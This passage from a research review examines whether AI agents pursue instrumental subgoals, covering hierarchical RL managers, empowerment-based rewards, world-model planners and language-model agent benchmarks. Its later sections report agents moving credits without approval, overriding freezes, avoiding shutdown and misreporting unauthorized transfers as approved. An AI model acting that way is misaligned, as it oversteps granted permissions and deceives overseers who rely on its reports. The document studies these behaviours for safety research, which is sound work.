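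In Ant Fall, the manager's subgoals clustered around the crossing point, while HRAC's were scattered. In Ant Push, Srivastava and Jerath marked the zone from which a push would permanently block the goal. After 1 million steps, the robot's end points often fell inside that zone. After 3 million, far fewer did, and after 5 million they formed a tight cluster outside it.

Avoiding an irreversible mistake is similar to keeping options open, and it is the behavior in these task-trained hierarchies closest to what Turner and colleagues' theorems are about. But there are two reasons not to count it as evidence of convergence. The manager preserved the option it needed for its only goal, as any competent agent with that goal would have. Srivastava and Jerath also attribute the risk aversion to the bonus they added, so it did not come from task reward alone.

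### Whether anyone varied the final goal

Some of this research uses more than one final goal. Hwang and colleagues compared the methods with random goals as well as fixed ones, and Srivastava and Jerath's formal model draws a new goal at the start of each episode. Both papers mainly report success rates, training curves and plots of individual tasks. Neither paper's main results include a count of how often the same subgoal recurs as the final goal changes, which is the evidence needed to support the convergence thesis.

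Moving the goal around a maze would be a weak version of the test, because every goal would be a location and the walls would make the same corridors recur however the manager had learned. A stronger test would use different kinds of goals, such as delivering a parcel, switching off a lamp and guarding a door, and offer the manager a resource that helps with many of them but isn't necessary for any.

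### Empowerment

Some researchers skip the question of whether agents will come to value open options and reward them for it directly. The usual measure is empowerment, which says how much an agent's behavior can influence its future states. It comes from information theory and builds on entropy, which Aubret and colleagues define as the average amount of information needed to determine the value of a random variable. If Z is the behavior the agent picks in state s and S′ is the state it later ends up in, then

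Empowerment(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | Z, s) ]

The first entropy is high when the agent could end up in many different states. The second is high when the result is uncertain even if you know what the agent chose to do. The maximum is over the ways the agent could behave. A robot that can reliably reach any of four places has an empowerment of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one place out of four. If a storm blows the robot to one of the four places at random, whatever it does, the two entropies are equal and its empowerment is zero, as it is for a robot that no longer works.

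Srivastava and Jerath point out that their bonus covers only the second entropy. It rewards predictable results but not a variety of them, so a robot rewarded only with this bonus could do well by standing still.

Empowerment resembles POWER but doesn't use reward functions, and the two can give different results. The table compares them for an agent that can reach any of n outcomes in one step and stay there, with independent rewards between 0 and 1. The comparison follows from the two definitions and does not come from a published source.

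| Outcomes within reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | about 10 bits |

As the number of available outcomes grows, POWER soon levels off, because an agent that can choose among a thousand outcomes will almost always find a good one. But empowerment grows by one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles. An agent trained to maximize empowerment therefore has a reason to keep collecting options long after more of them would stop helping with almost any goal, so it may seek options more than an agent with an ordinary goal would.

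In other cases, POWER is more sensitive. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent can stay at either spot in the right room but can't stay at the upper spot in the left room, so POWER is higher in the right room. Empowerment, measured by where the agent can be after a fixed number of steps, is 1 bit in both rooms, because the agent can always time its move to reach the upper spot on the last step.

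### What agents do when empowerment is the reward

*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) uses a hierarchy to make empowerment easier to compute over long periods. Each level learns the largest set of goals it can reliably reach in a few steps, and these goals become the actions of the level above. If each level takes up to ten steps, one level covers goals up to ten primitive actions away, two levels up to a hundred, and four levels up to ten thousand.

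The agents first learned their skills without any task reward, then learned to reach goals that the researchers placed in a given area. Agents with an extra level did better, often by a wide margin. A four-level Ant could handle an area of up to 800 by 800 units, and the longest trips took more than 13 minutes of movement. An earlier method based on similar ideas had only partly covered an area of 30 by 30. This supports the previous section's conclusion that a chain of short-sighted levels can reach very far.

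It is less informative about which subgoals a manager would choose. The agent learns as many skills as it can from where it is, but doesn't look for a better starting point. Goals are also defined by the position of the robot's body, so there are no resources to gather. The set of goals has to be a box that grows into neighboring space, so the method doesn't work in a maze, where doorways would be useful subgoals.

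Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents that do look for a better starting point. They distinguish effective empowerment, the influence an agent gets from a particular set of skills, from potential empowerment, the most influence any set of skills could give it from a certain state. One policy learns a set of skills, and the number of clearly different things these skills can do from a state is used to estimate that state's potential empowerment. A second policy earns reward for going to states where the estimate is high. The second policy therefore seeks states that offer more influence, as people worry a manager would, but the two policies are not a manager and an executor because neither gives the other subgoals.

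The largest test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, and early in training it built a rough shelter from plants and tables when enemies came out at night. It typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements without reward for them. The best earlier method for exploring without task reward unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. When Ji and colleagues rewarded an agent only for staying alive, it learned to survive but not to make more complex things.

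Gathering resources, making tools and staying alive are almost exactly the subgoals on Omohundro's list. But Ji and colleagues defined empowerment in Crafter over the agent's inventory, because they didn't want the agent to practice things like lowering its own health. Rewarding control over an inventory is close to rewarding collecting things. Survival and shelter are more like true instrumental subgoals, since the reward doesn't include them and a dead agent controls no inventory. Even so, they served one final goal, which the researchers had picked because it amounts to having options.

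Their experiments with the Ant show that the subgoal an agent chooses depends on what counts as an outcome. When empowerment covered the full state of the robot and a nearby ball, the agent walked to the middle of the arena, where it could go in any direction. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the agent walked to the ball in the same arena. The theorems' predictions also depend on what counts as an outcome. Ji and colleagues warn that if outcomes are not restricted, an agent could gain empowerment by changing meaningless variables that it controls, which is a practical version of the problem in Thorstad's Dreamland.

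### Rewarding an agent for someone else's options

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used instrumental convergence to train an agent to help another. If open options are useful for most goals, an agent can help another whose goal it doesn't know by giving it more options. They cite the theorems of Turner and colleagues in support. Their helper's reward is based on either the number of states the other agent, the leader, could reach within n steps or the entropy of the leader's future state. Under certain conditions, the entropy version equals the leader's empowerment.

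In one small grid, the leader's goal was to get an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper had no information about the apple. It learned to stand on the switch when it counted the leader's options far enough ahead and its discount factor was high enough. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it didn't learn this, and the leader never got the apple.

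In another grid, the door was always open and the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the leader needed no help. Entering the corridor temporarily reduced the leader's options. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood at the entrance and kept the leader out, but with a longer horizon it moved out of the way.

Blocking the corridor counts as control over another party, because the leader could reach the apple until the helper moved into the way. The reward was designed to produce the opposite effect, but the helper counted how many places the leader could go and had no way of knowing which one mattered. This mistake resembles the theorems' problem of counting every outcome equally, except that here it harmed another agent.

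The helpers did better in larger tests. In a game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the leader earned about as much reward as when its partner was trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader by blocking its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because their reward gives feedback at every step, while being caught is rare.

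These studies all show that agents can be trained to keep their options open, and that agents trained this way gather things, stay alive and move to central places. They can't show that a manager trained on some other reward would learn to do the same, because the researchers built the preference for open options into the training.

### A test with many reward functions

Separating an emergent preference from a built-in one would require testing many reward functions in a single environment. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment. It uses the lobby again and adds a third subgoal, "get the brick", which takes as long as fetching the key but opens nothing. The brick provides a baseline for how often managers pick up objects by mistake or out of habit.

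1. Train one executor to carry out every subgoal, then stop its training so that all the managers work with the same one.
2. Draw 200 reward functions, each with independent random rewards between 0 and 1 for the four outcomes.
3. Train a new manager for each reward function, using task reward alone and a discount factor of 0.95 per macro-step.
4. Record each manager's first subgoal and where the executor actually went.
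5. Repeat with managers that also receive a bonus of 0.1 for having the key, as a comparison group with a built-in preference.

If the managers learn well, those trained on task reward alone should fetch the key first in about 71% of cases. With 200 reward functions, chance could shift that figure by up to about 6 points in either direction. The bonus raises the expected share to 81%, which is close enough to 71% that counting first subgoals would be a poor way to tell the groups apart.

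Splitting the reward functions solves this. In about 58 of the 200 cases, finishing immediately is the best choice.

| Manager's reward | Fetches the key when the key is worth it | Fetches the key when finishing now is better |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Always | Never |
| Task reward plus a bonus for the key | Always | In about a third of cases |

These figures assume perfect learners. Real managers will make mistakes in both columns, and how often they fetch the brick gives a rough idea of how many. If managers trained only on task reward fetch the key when doing so doesn't increase that reward, and do so much more often than they fetch the brick, they have a preference that their reward doesn't explain.

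A manager that has learned from many tasks is more likely to have such a preference. A second version of the experiment would therefore train a single manager on a mixture of reward functions, with the current one as part of its input, and then test it on new reward functions for which the key is useless. A manager that had needed the key in most of its training tasks might still fetch it. This preference would be emergent, and it would be more relevant to capable general-purpose agents than anything learned in a single maze.

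To test whether the theorems explain the results, researchers could lower the discount factor to the 0.4 that Hwang and colleagues used, or remove two of the outcomes behind the key. If the theorems are the explanation, managers should then fetch the key much less often. Researchers could also address Thorstad's objection to random permutations by replacing the random rewards with ones that designers might actually write, such as a fixed reward for finishing the task.

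Testing for control requires a second robot that needs the same key. The experimenters could then count how often the first robot takes the key without needing it, and check whether it gives the key back once it has finished.

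## Subgoal choice in planners that search a learned world model

Testing a manager on 200 reward functions normally requires training 200 managers. A planner that searches a world model avoids most of this work because it has no trained preferences about which subgoals to choose. Its operator supplies a new goal, usually an image, and the search produces new subgoals without further training. This would make such planners convenient for a convergence test, but nobody appears to have published one, and researchers have so far set goals that give a planner little reason to gather resources or keep options open.

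### From a goal image to a subgoal

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, published in April 2026, describes a planner called HWM that learns two world models from recordings, without any reward. Both models work on latent states. An encoder produces these by compressing each camera image into a list of numbers. The fast model predicts the result of one short action at a time, while the slow model predicts the result of a macro-action, which is a compact code for a sequence of primitive actions. On a real robot arm, this code has four numbers.

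In symbols, its planning loop is:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states z and g.
2. The manager searches for H macro-actions, l₁ to l_H, that minimize ‖g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z)‖, where F₂ is the slow model.
3. The first latent state along the best path becomes the subgoal, z̃.
4. The executor searches for h primitive actions, a₁ to a_h, that minimize ‖z̃ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z)‖, where F₁ is the fast model.
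5. The robot carries out the first of these actions, and both levels plan again from a new image.

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. On the robot arm, the manager's search samples 3,000 macro-action sequences, keeps the 22 that end closest to the goal, and samples the next 3,000 around those. It does this 15 times.

The slow model helps because small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Looking two seconds ahead takes up to 16 predictions from the fast model but one from the slow model. In tests on recorded robot motion, the fast model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the slow model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half.

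### What the hierarchy adds

Picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere is hard for a flat planner, because the arm has to reach for the cup before the scene starts to look more like the goal. A planner that only tries to reduce the distance to the goal image can get stuck moving the arm directly toward its final position. The flat planner failed in all 50 attempts with a cup and all 50 with a box, while HWM succeeded in 70% of the attempts with the cup and 60% of those with the box. On drawer tasks, HWM raised the success rate from about 30% to 70%.

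In a further experiment, the researchers gave the flat planner a photograph of the arm at the point where it should grasp the object, and set reaching that position as its first goal. The success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both objects. The fast model was therefore good enough, and the planner had failed because it lacked an instrumental subgoal. HWM's manager found such subgoals without help most of the time.

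HWM also did better than the flat planner in simulation. On the maze tasks with the longest routes from start to goal, it succeeded 83% of the time. The paper reports both 44% and 63% for the flat planner on these tasks, so the improvement is either 39 or 20 percentage points. On Push-T, which requires pushing a T-shaped block into a given position, HWM's advantage grew with the distance to the goal. Later papers have also used Push-T, so several planners can be compared on it.

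### When the search exploits the model

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a manager like HWM's to LeWorldModel, a small flat planner, without changing the flat planner's own models. The combination, Hi-LeWM, did worse than the flat planner alone. With the goal 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%.

To find the cause, they replaced the manager's subgoals with future states from the same recording the goal came from. Success rose to 73.3%, so the executor could carry out good subgoals and the manager was choosing bad ones. They then measured how far the slow model's predictions were from the recorded states in a plan of two macro-actions.

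| Source of the macro-actions | Error at the first state | Error at the second state |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The manager's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search scores a plan only by its final state, and the predicted final state matched almost perfectly. But the predicted first state, which the executor receives as its subgoal, was over four times as far from the recording as it was when the model used the recorded macro-actions. A good plan can take a different route from the recording, so this distance alone wouldn't prove a fault. Together with the low success rate and decoded images of vague, badly placed subgoals, it suggests that the search had exploited errors in the slow model.

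Searching more plans can make the planner more likely to choose one that relies on a model error. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a jump to the goal for one macro-action sequence in a thousand. A single random sequence would almost never trigger the error, but a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and the search would rank it near the top. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these false shortcuts "wormholes".

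The usual remedy is to keep the search close to the model's training data. HWM records the macro-actions that its encoder produced during training and keeps each number in a candidate macro-action between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its recorded values. These limits still permit combinations of ordinary values that never occurred together in training. Caselli and colleagues instead start each candidate from a complete macro-action sequence taken from the training recordings, and the search then makes small changes to it. This raised success from 38.7% to 48.7% at 50 steps and from 15.3% to 32.7% at 75 steps.

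Planning once and then following the subgoals in order raised the figure at 50 steps further, to 64.0%. At 75 steps it reached only 22.0%, probably because a manager that doesn't replan can't correct an inaccurate forecast. On a second task, moving a cube with a simulated arm, keeping the search near the recordings made little difference at any distance.

ID-WM, the planner that Zhou and colleagues developed, represents the manager's choices in another way. Its upper level is a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into a plausible sample. Here, the sample is a state that the agent could reach within a set number of steps. The manager searches over the noise, so the model should turn whatever it picks into a reachable state. Unusual noise can still produce unrealistic ones, so the manager minimizes

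distance from the final predicted state to the goal + α · average of (max(0, |zᵢ| − τ))ᵖ

where zᵢ is one number in the noise, τ is the size above which the penalty starts, and α and p set how severe it is. With τ = 2 and p = 2, for example, a value of 1.5 costs nothing, a value of 3 adds 1 to the sum being averaged, and a value of 5 adds 9.

The table gives success rates on Push-T from camera images, by the number of steps between start and goal.

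| Tests and planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWM's developers: flat | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| HWM's developers: HWM | 89% | 78% | 61% |
| Hi-LeWM's developers: flat | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| Hi-LeWM's developers: free search | 89% | 39% | 15% |
| Hi-LeWM's developers: search near recordings | 89% | 49% | 33% |
| ID-WM's developers: flat | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| ID-WM's developers: HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% |
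| ID-WM's developers: ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% |

Both HWM and the flat planner did far worse at longer distances in Zhou and colleagues' tests than in those run by HWM's developers. The two sets of tests probably differ in difficulty or tuning, so it would be wrong to rank HWM and ID-WM by their best figures. Comparisons within each set are more reliable, and they show that a hierarchy can help a great deal over long distances but that a badly constrained search can cancel the benefit.

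This fault also makes odd subgoals harder to interpret. If a manager sends a robot to a cupboard that has nothing to do with its task, the cupboard may contain something useful, or the manager's model may contain a false shortcut. Training a second world model on the same recordings with a different random seed could help tell these apart. The manager should usually still choose a useful detour when it plans with the second model, while many false shortcuts should disappear.

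### Coarser goals and trained choices

HWM's two levels share a latent space, while in H-JEPA, Zhang and colleagues let each level learn its own. Each level keeps the information that helps it predict over its own time span and tends to lose the rest. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs. The executor's predictions only have to match the subgoal in the latent space of the level above, so the robot can reach a corner in whatever pose is convenient.

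On this maze, the success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. When Zhang and colleagues removed the managers from the three-level system and had the executor measure its distance to the goal in an upper level's space, the success rate was at most 22%, so most of the gain came from the subgoals. On Push-T, a third level hurt performance, likely because the recordings for that task were too short to give the upper levels enough training examples.

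Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, removed the manager's search. They froze a trained HWM and added a small network that takes the current state, the goal and the number of steps left, and produces the input from which the slow model predicts the subgoal. They trained the network on recorded journeys, treating each journey's last state as its goal and rewarding predictions that stayed close to the recorded states in between. Their comparison uses 50 fixed tasks in each of four simulated environments. In this paper, H-JEPA has two levels.

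| Environment | Step limit | Flat | HWM with search | H-JEPA with search | HWM with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 30 | 26.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
| Push-T | 90 | 46.7% | 48.7% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Four rooms | 210 | 40.0% | 72.0% | 78.7% | 100.0% |
| Ant maze | 350 | 18.0% | 35.3% | 37.3% | 71.1% |

In a version of the Cube test where the network had to choose from the same four-number macro-actions as the search, the network succeeded 73.3% of the time and the search 48.0%. Both used the same slow model, so the search itself must have caused many of its failures. Subgoals spaced evenly along a straight line between the start and goal latents had success rates below 5%. A point halfway between two encoded images may not correspond to a state the robot can reach.

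A manager that searches picks a subgoal because the world model predicts that it leads to the goal. A network trained on recordings also learns the habits of the operators who made them, a problem that search avoids. If those operators always recharged a robot before a long trip, the network might learn to send it to the charger even when its battery was full.

### What a goal image can reveal

These planners choose instrumental subgoals. HWM's arm goes to the cup because the cup has to move, even though reaching for it can take the scene further from the goal image. The subgoal recurs across all ten arrangements of the pick-and-place task, but this shows only that the researchers chose ten goals that all required moving the object.

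HWM's manager minimizes the distance between the final predicted state and the goal. As long as the plan reaches the goal within its horizon, arriving early, saving energy or having a spare route doesn't improve the plan's score. Optional subgoals, such as acquiring a resource that would make the task easier but isn't needed, therefore have no value under this objective. Zhou and colleagues show two plans for the same Push-T goal, one turning the block clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Both worked, and the objective gives the manager little reason to prefer either.

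Keeping extra resources can count against a plan when the goal is an image. If the image shows an empty gripper, a robot that finishes while holding a useful tool is further from its goal. A reward for one feature, such as a cup's position, would be unaffected by the tool. The penalty doesn't cover anything outside the image or anything the encoder discards, so a robot could stockpile tools in another room without worsening its score.

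Staying operational is just as hard to test. The tasks end after a few hundred steps, or at most 2,000 in ID-WM's main tests, and nothing after that affects the score. The published tasks don't include a battery to recharge or a person trying to switch the agent off. In Hi-LeWM's tests, each goal was a later moment from a recording of someone doing the task, so reaching it never required anything the demonstrator hadn't done.

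None of this shows that such planners are safe under other objectives. Changing the goal image redirects them to a different outcome, the kind of retargetability that Turner and Tadepalli worry about. If the objective made resources useful and the world model predicted their effects correctly, the planner could start pursuing them as subgoals without any retraining.

### What would make resources worth gathering

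No published test has put these planners in such conditions, so the examples here are calculations from possible objectives. Three changes matter most, and the first is to reward the agent over an open-ended period. For example, suppose a robot's battery lasts 100 steps and takes 20 steps to recharge. If the robot has one parcel to deliver, 60 steps away, it can ignore the charger. If it earns a reward for every delivery and each takes 20 steps, it can make only five deliveries without recharging before it stops forever. By recharging, it can make 50 deliveries in 1,200 steps. An engineer's plan to switch the robot off at step 300 would not affect the single delivery, but it would prevent most of the 50.

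The world also has to contain resources that run out, like the battery, or that remain useful after the robot uses them, like a cart. Suppose the cart takes 30 steps to fetch and saves 5 steps on each delivery. The robot breaks even on its sixth delivery, so fetching the cart is worthwhile only if the robot expects to make at least seven.

Uncertainty about later goals gives the agent a reason to keep options open. A designer could add this to the manager's objective:

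distance to the current goal + w · average over possible next goals of the steps needed to reach them

where w sets how much the next task counts. Suppose a robot has finished its task and is holding a key that it could put back. If three in four possible next tasks need the key, and going back for it would take 10 steps, keeping it saves 7.5 steps on average. The robot should keep the key unless carrying it costs more than that, even though the current task no longer needs it. If another robot needs the same key, the first one's precaution also takes an option away from someone else.

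Changing the objective wouldn't be enough. The planner would have to predict far enough ahead to include the benefit, and HWM's arm plans only two macro-actions at a time, using a slow model trained on clips of at most four seconds. Chaining subgoals can help an agent reach more distant goals, but only if the manager can estimate what lies beyond its plan. The recordings would also have to include batteries running down or people switching robots off. Otherwise the world model has no basis for predicting these events, and keeping the search close to the recordings makes the manager less likely to find a response to them.

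Latent distance is also a poor substitute for the number of steps to a goal. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the lowest level of a three-level H-JEPA, almost every location away from the goal looked equally distant. At the upper levels, distance rose more steadily along the corridors, so it might be a better guide to which positions are close to many possible goals.

### Reading a latent subgoal

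A subgoal in these systems is a list or grid of unlabeled numbers. LeWorldModel encodes a whole image as 192 numbers. The meaning is spread across the list, so no single number has to stand for "gripper closed" or "near the door". Retraining the encoder would produce different numbers for the same image.

Researchers train a separate network, called a decoder, to turn latent states back into images. HWM's decoder is not used in planning, but its images show roughly where the manager's plan puts the arm and often whether the gripper would touch an object. In the maze, a simpler decoder outputs only the agent's coordinates, which are easy to plot on a map.

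The executor may be unable to reach a subgoal even if the subgoal's decoded image is clear. Caselli and colleagues checked Hi-LeWM's decoder using a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Images decoded from real states scored 0.991, and those decoded from predicted states scored 0.983. But the check used macro-actions from recordings. Images of the subgoals chosen by the manager's search, which are the ones a person most needs to inspect, were much less clear.

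A blurry image doesn't prove that a subgoal is bad, either. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* found that shorter macro-action codes gave blurrier images, but a moderately short code produced the best plans. Longer codes let the manager choose subgoals that the executor struggled to reach. Someone who approved only the sharpest images might therefore approve worse plans.

Decoding also can't recover information the encoder has discarded. In one of H-JEPA's environments, an agent shares four rooms with a dot that moves independently and sometimes teleports. In images decoded from higher levels, the dot fades while the agent stays visible, because the dot's position is hard to predict far ahead. A person walking through a warehouse might also be hard to predict. If the manager's level therefore kept no information about people, a picture of its subgoal could show an empty aisle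 even with someone standing there in the camera's view.

Even a perfect picture would show only the state the manager has chosen as its subgoal. If it shows the robot holding a key, the robot might need the key for this task, be keeping it for a later one, or be following a shortcut that exists only in its model. Distinguishing these explanations still requires changing the goal to one that doesn't need the key.

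## Tests of instrumental behaviour in language-model planners

A language-model agent writes its plans and commands as text, so an observer can usually see when it takes a resource or disables an off switch. Researchers have also given these agents tasks involving resources that run out and impending shutdowns, which the world-model planners never faced. These tasks are therefore the most direct tests of instrumental behaviour so far. In nearly all of them, though, the same agent plans and acts, so they show how a model chooses steps toward a goal but not how a separate planning level would change those choices.

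### Shortcuts in office tasks

In the best-controlled of these tests, *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven command-line tasks of the kind a remote office worker might do. For each task, the agent can read about an official procedure in its workspace and can also discover a shortcut there. The prompt does not mention the shortcut.

In the budget task, for example, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, which would slow its service for customers. The agent is allowed to scale down the team's services and request more credits. It can also take a shortcut by using a finance tool in the same workspace to move credits from another team, which normally requires the finance department's approval. The shortcuts in the other tasks are to draw on a restricted reserve so that an audit passes, submit a job under a more privileged account,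 override a maintenance freeze, disable the controls that will end a training run, keep a computer running past its shutdown date, and leave hidden notes for a later session. Avoiding shutdown and taking resources are standard examples of convergent subgoals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other shortcuts are closer to ordinary rule-breaking.

A program checked the state of each workspace, for example whether credits had moved, so the main results don't depend on interpreting the agent's reasoning. Each model did each task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the researchers added to the count after reading the transcripts.

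| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with a vague policy | 14 |
| Forbidden, task described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

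The paper gives the first and last counts, and the others are calculated from its percentage differences and total. The 5.1% average combines very different situations. In 18 of the 86 runs, the agent had permission to take the shortcut. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or about 2%.

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, and calling the task critical had none. The blocked-route result shows that some models break a rule when they cannot otherwise finish the task. It is not evidence of convergence, because blocking the route made the shortcut a necessary subgoal, in the sense used earlier.

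The two conditions with permission give better evidence of why agents take shortcuts. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. The useless shortcut provides a baseline, as the brick does in the lobby experiment proposed earlier. The low baseline suggests that these agents took the shortcut because it helped with the task, not because of a general preference for resources.

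The models differed widely in how often they took the shortcut. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their runs and account for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, although zero cases in 168 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

In two runs of the budget task, the official route was blocked and the agent was still 500 credits short after trying the approved steps. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, moved 500 credits from the other team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. A review of the transcripts, which relied on other language models, confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. Some agents then misreported what they had done. Gemini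 3 Flash, for instance, described an unauthorized transfer as approved by finance.

Simple changes to the workspace made the models take shortcuts less often. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, with the official route blocked. Without these changes, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a clearer statement of the rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck each cut this to 4 of 18. When the models had the approved way to report, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report. But in one of the other four, the agent filed its report only after overriding the maintenance freeze and finishing the deployment.

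Only 11 transcripts contained a clear sign that the model suspected a test, although a model may suspect one without writing so. A bigger limitation for the question of convergence is that each task has its own shortcut, so the experiment can't show whether an agent picks the same subgoal for many different final goals. The tasks were also short, and none involved several agents working together.

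### Whether reinforcement learning increases the behavior

Reinforcement learning trains a model to get results, so it might strengthen any tendency to pursue instrumental goals. He, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). It has 76 written scenarios in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model under test replies in text, and a second language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. A reply that scores 0.5 or more counts as instrumental.

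Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied the benchmark to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released its intermediate stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

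With GPT-4o as judge, the instrumental rate was 25.0% after fine-tuning and rose to 38.2% before RLVR began. It peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of RLVR and was 11.8% in the final model. The rate also fell overall in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. These results count against the claim that reinforcement learning always makes models more instrumental.

The peak at step 200 is weak evidence of a real rise, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and the jump comes from nine scenarios. The final drop looks better supported under this judge, since 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental between fine-tuning and the final model, and only 3 changed the other way. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for the drop, but all are below 0.05.

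The larger problem is the judge. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same replies, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average. Agreement was highest for the final model, which they take to mean that its replies are easier to classify. The published figures would be more simply explained if Gemini had never scored any reply as instrumental. The last column below gives the agreement expected in that case.

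| Stage | Instrumental according to GPT-4o | Agreement with second judge | Agreement if second judge never said "instrumental" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The two columns on the right match exactly at 10 of the 16 stages and differ by at most three replies at the others. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at the first and last stages, as it would if the second judge gave almost everything a zero. An extremely strict judge or a software fault that recorded missing scores as zeros could produce this pattern. In either case, the rise and fall appear only in GPT-4o's scores, and confirming them would require human ratings of a sample.

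Another possible cause of the drop is the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per reply. A model trained to reason at length may reach the limit before it finishes reasoning, which leaves the judge with fewer plans to score. If later training lengthened the reasoning, the rate could fall without any change in what the model would eventually do.

Even a reliable drop would apply only to training on math and coding problems, which, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, give a model little direct incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. Reinforcement learning on week-long projects with budgets and deadlines might have a different effect.

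### How judges and scenarios distort the rate

Leading scenarios can inflate a score. One InstrumentalEval prompt has the model organize a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt. The prompt requests steps that humans might not notice and ends by inviting "indirect or subtle approaches". The judge's instructions define an instrumental goal as one that nobody explicitly requested, yet a cooperative reply to this prompt will list the kinds of steps the judge is instructed to detect. A model could score high because it follows suggestions, and more training could lower its score by making it less suggestible.

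Alparslan and colleagues checked for this by labeling the scenarios, 41 of which had a harmful tone. Tone and two other features of the wording explained only 15% of the variation in scores. In another check, they removed the pattern in the scores that best predicted a harmful tone. The average at every stage stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests that the procedure could not have changed the averages.

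Other studies show that how often models misbehave depends on the test setup. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the scheming rate to 74–81% for all four models tested. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that the rate of misbehaviour depended strongly on the persona given to the agent and on whether the scenario was presented as real. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite a study in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, and a later analysis that attributed much of this to unclear instructions.

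The effect of adding a goal may not be an artifact. Behaviour can be instrumental only if it serves some goal, so a clear goal should increase it if the theory is right. But a model may also read a forceful goal as an instruction to put that goal ahead of everything else, in which case the behaviour doesn't come from the model's own reasoning about means. *Instrumental Choices* separates these two explanations better because it varied the usefulness of the shortcut and the wording of the prompt independently.

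A model judge's errors can also distort low rates. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer, with ten tasks in a row in the same session. A model judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these flags. These errors affected only 0.4% of harmless tasks but made up more than a fifth of the flagged cases, because nearly all tasks were harmless. Some of the flagged behavior was confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on one without instructions, guessing what it involved.

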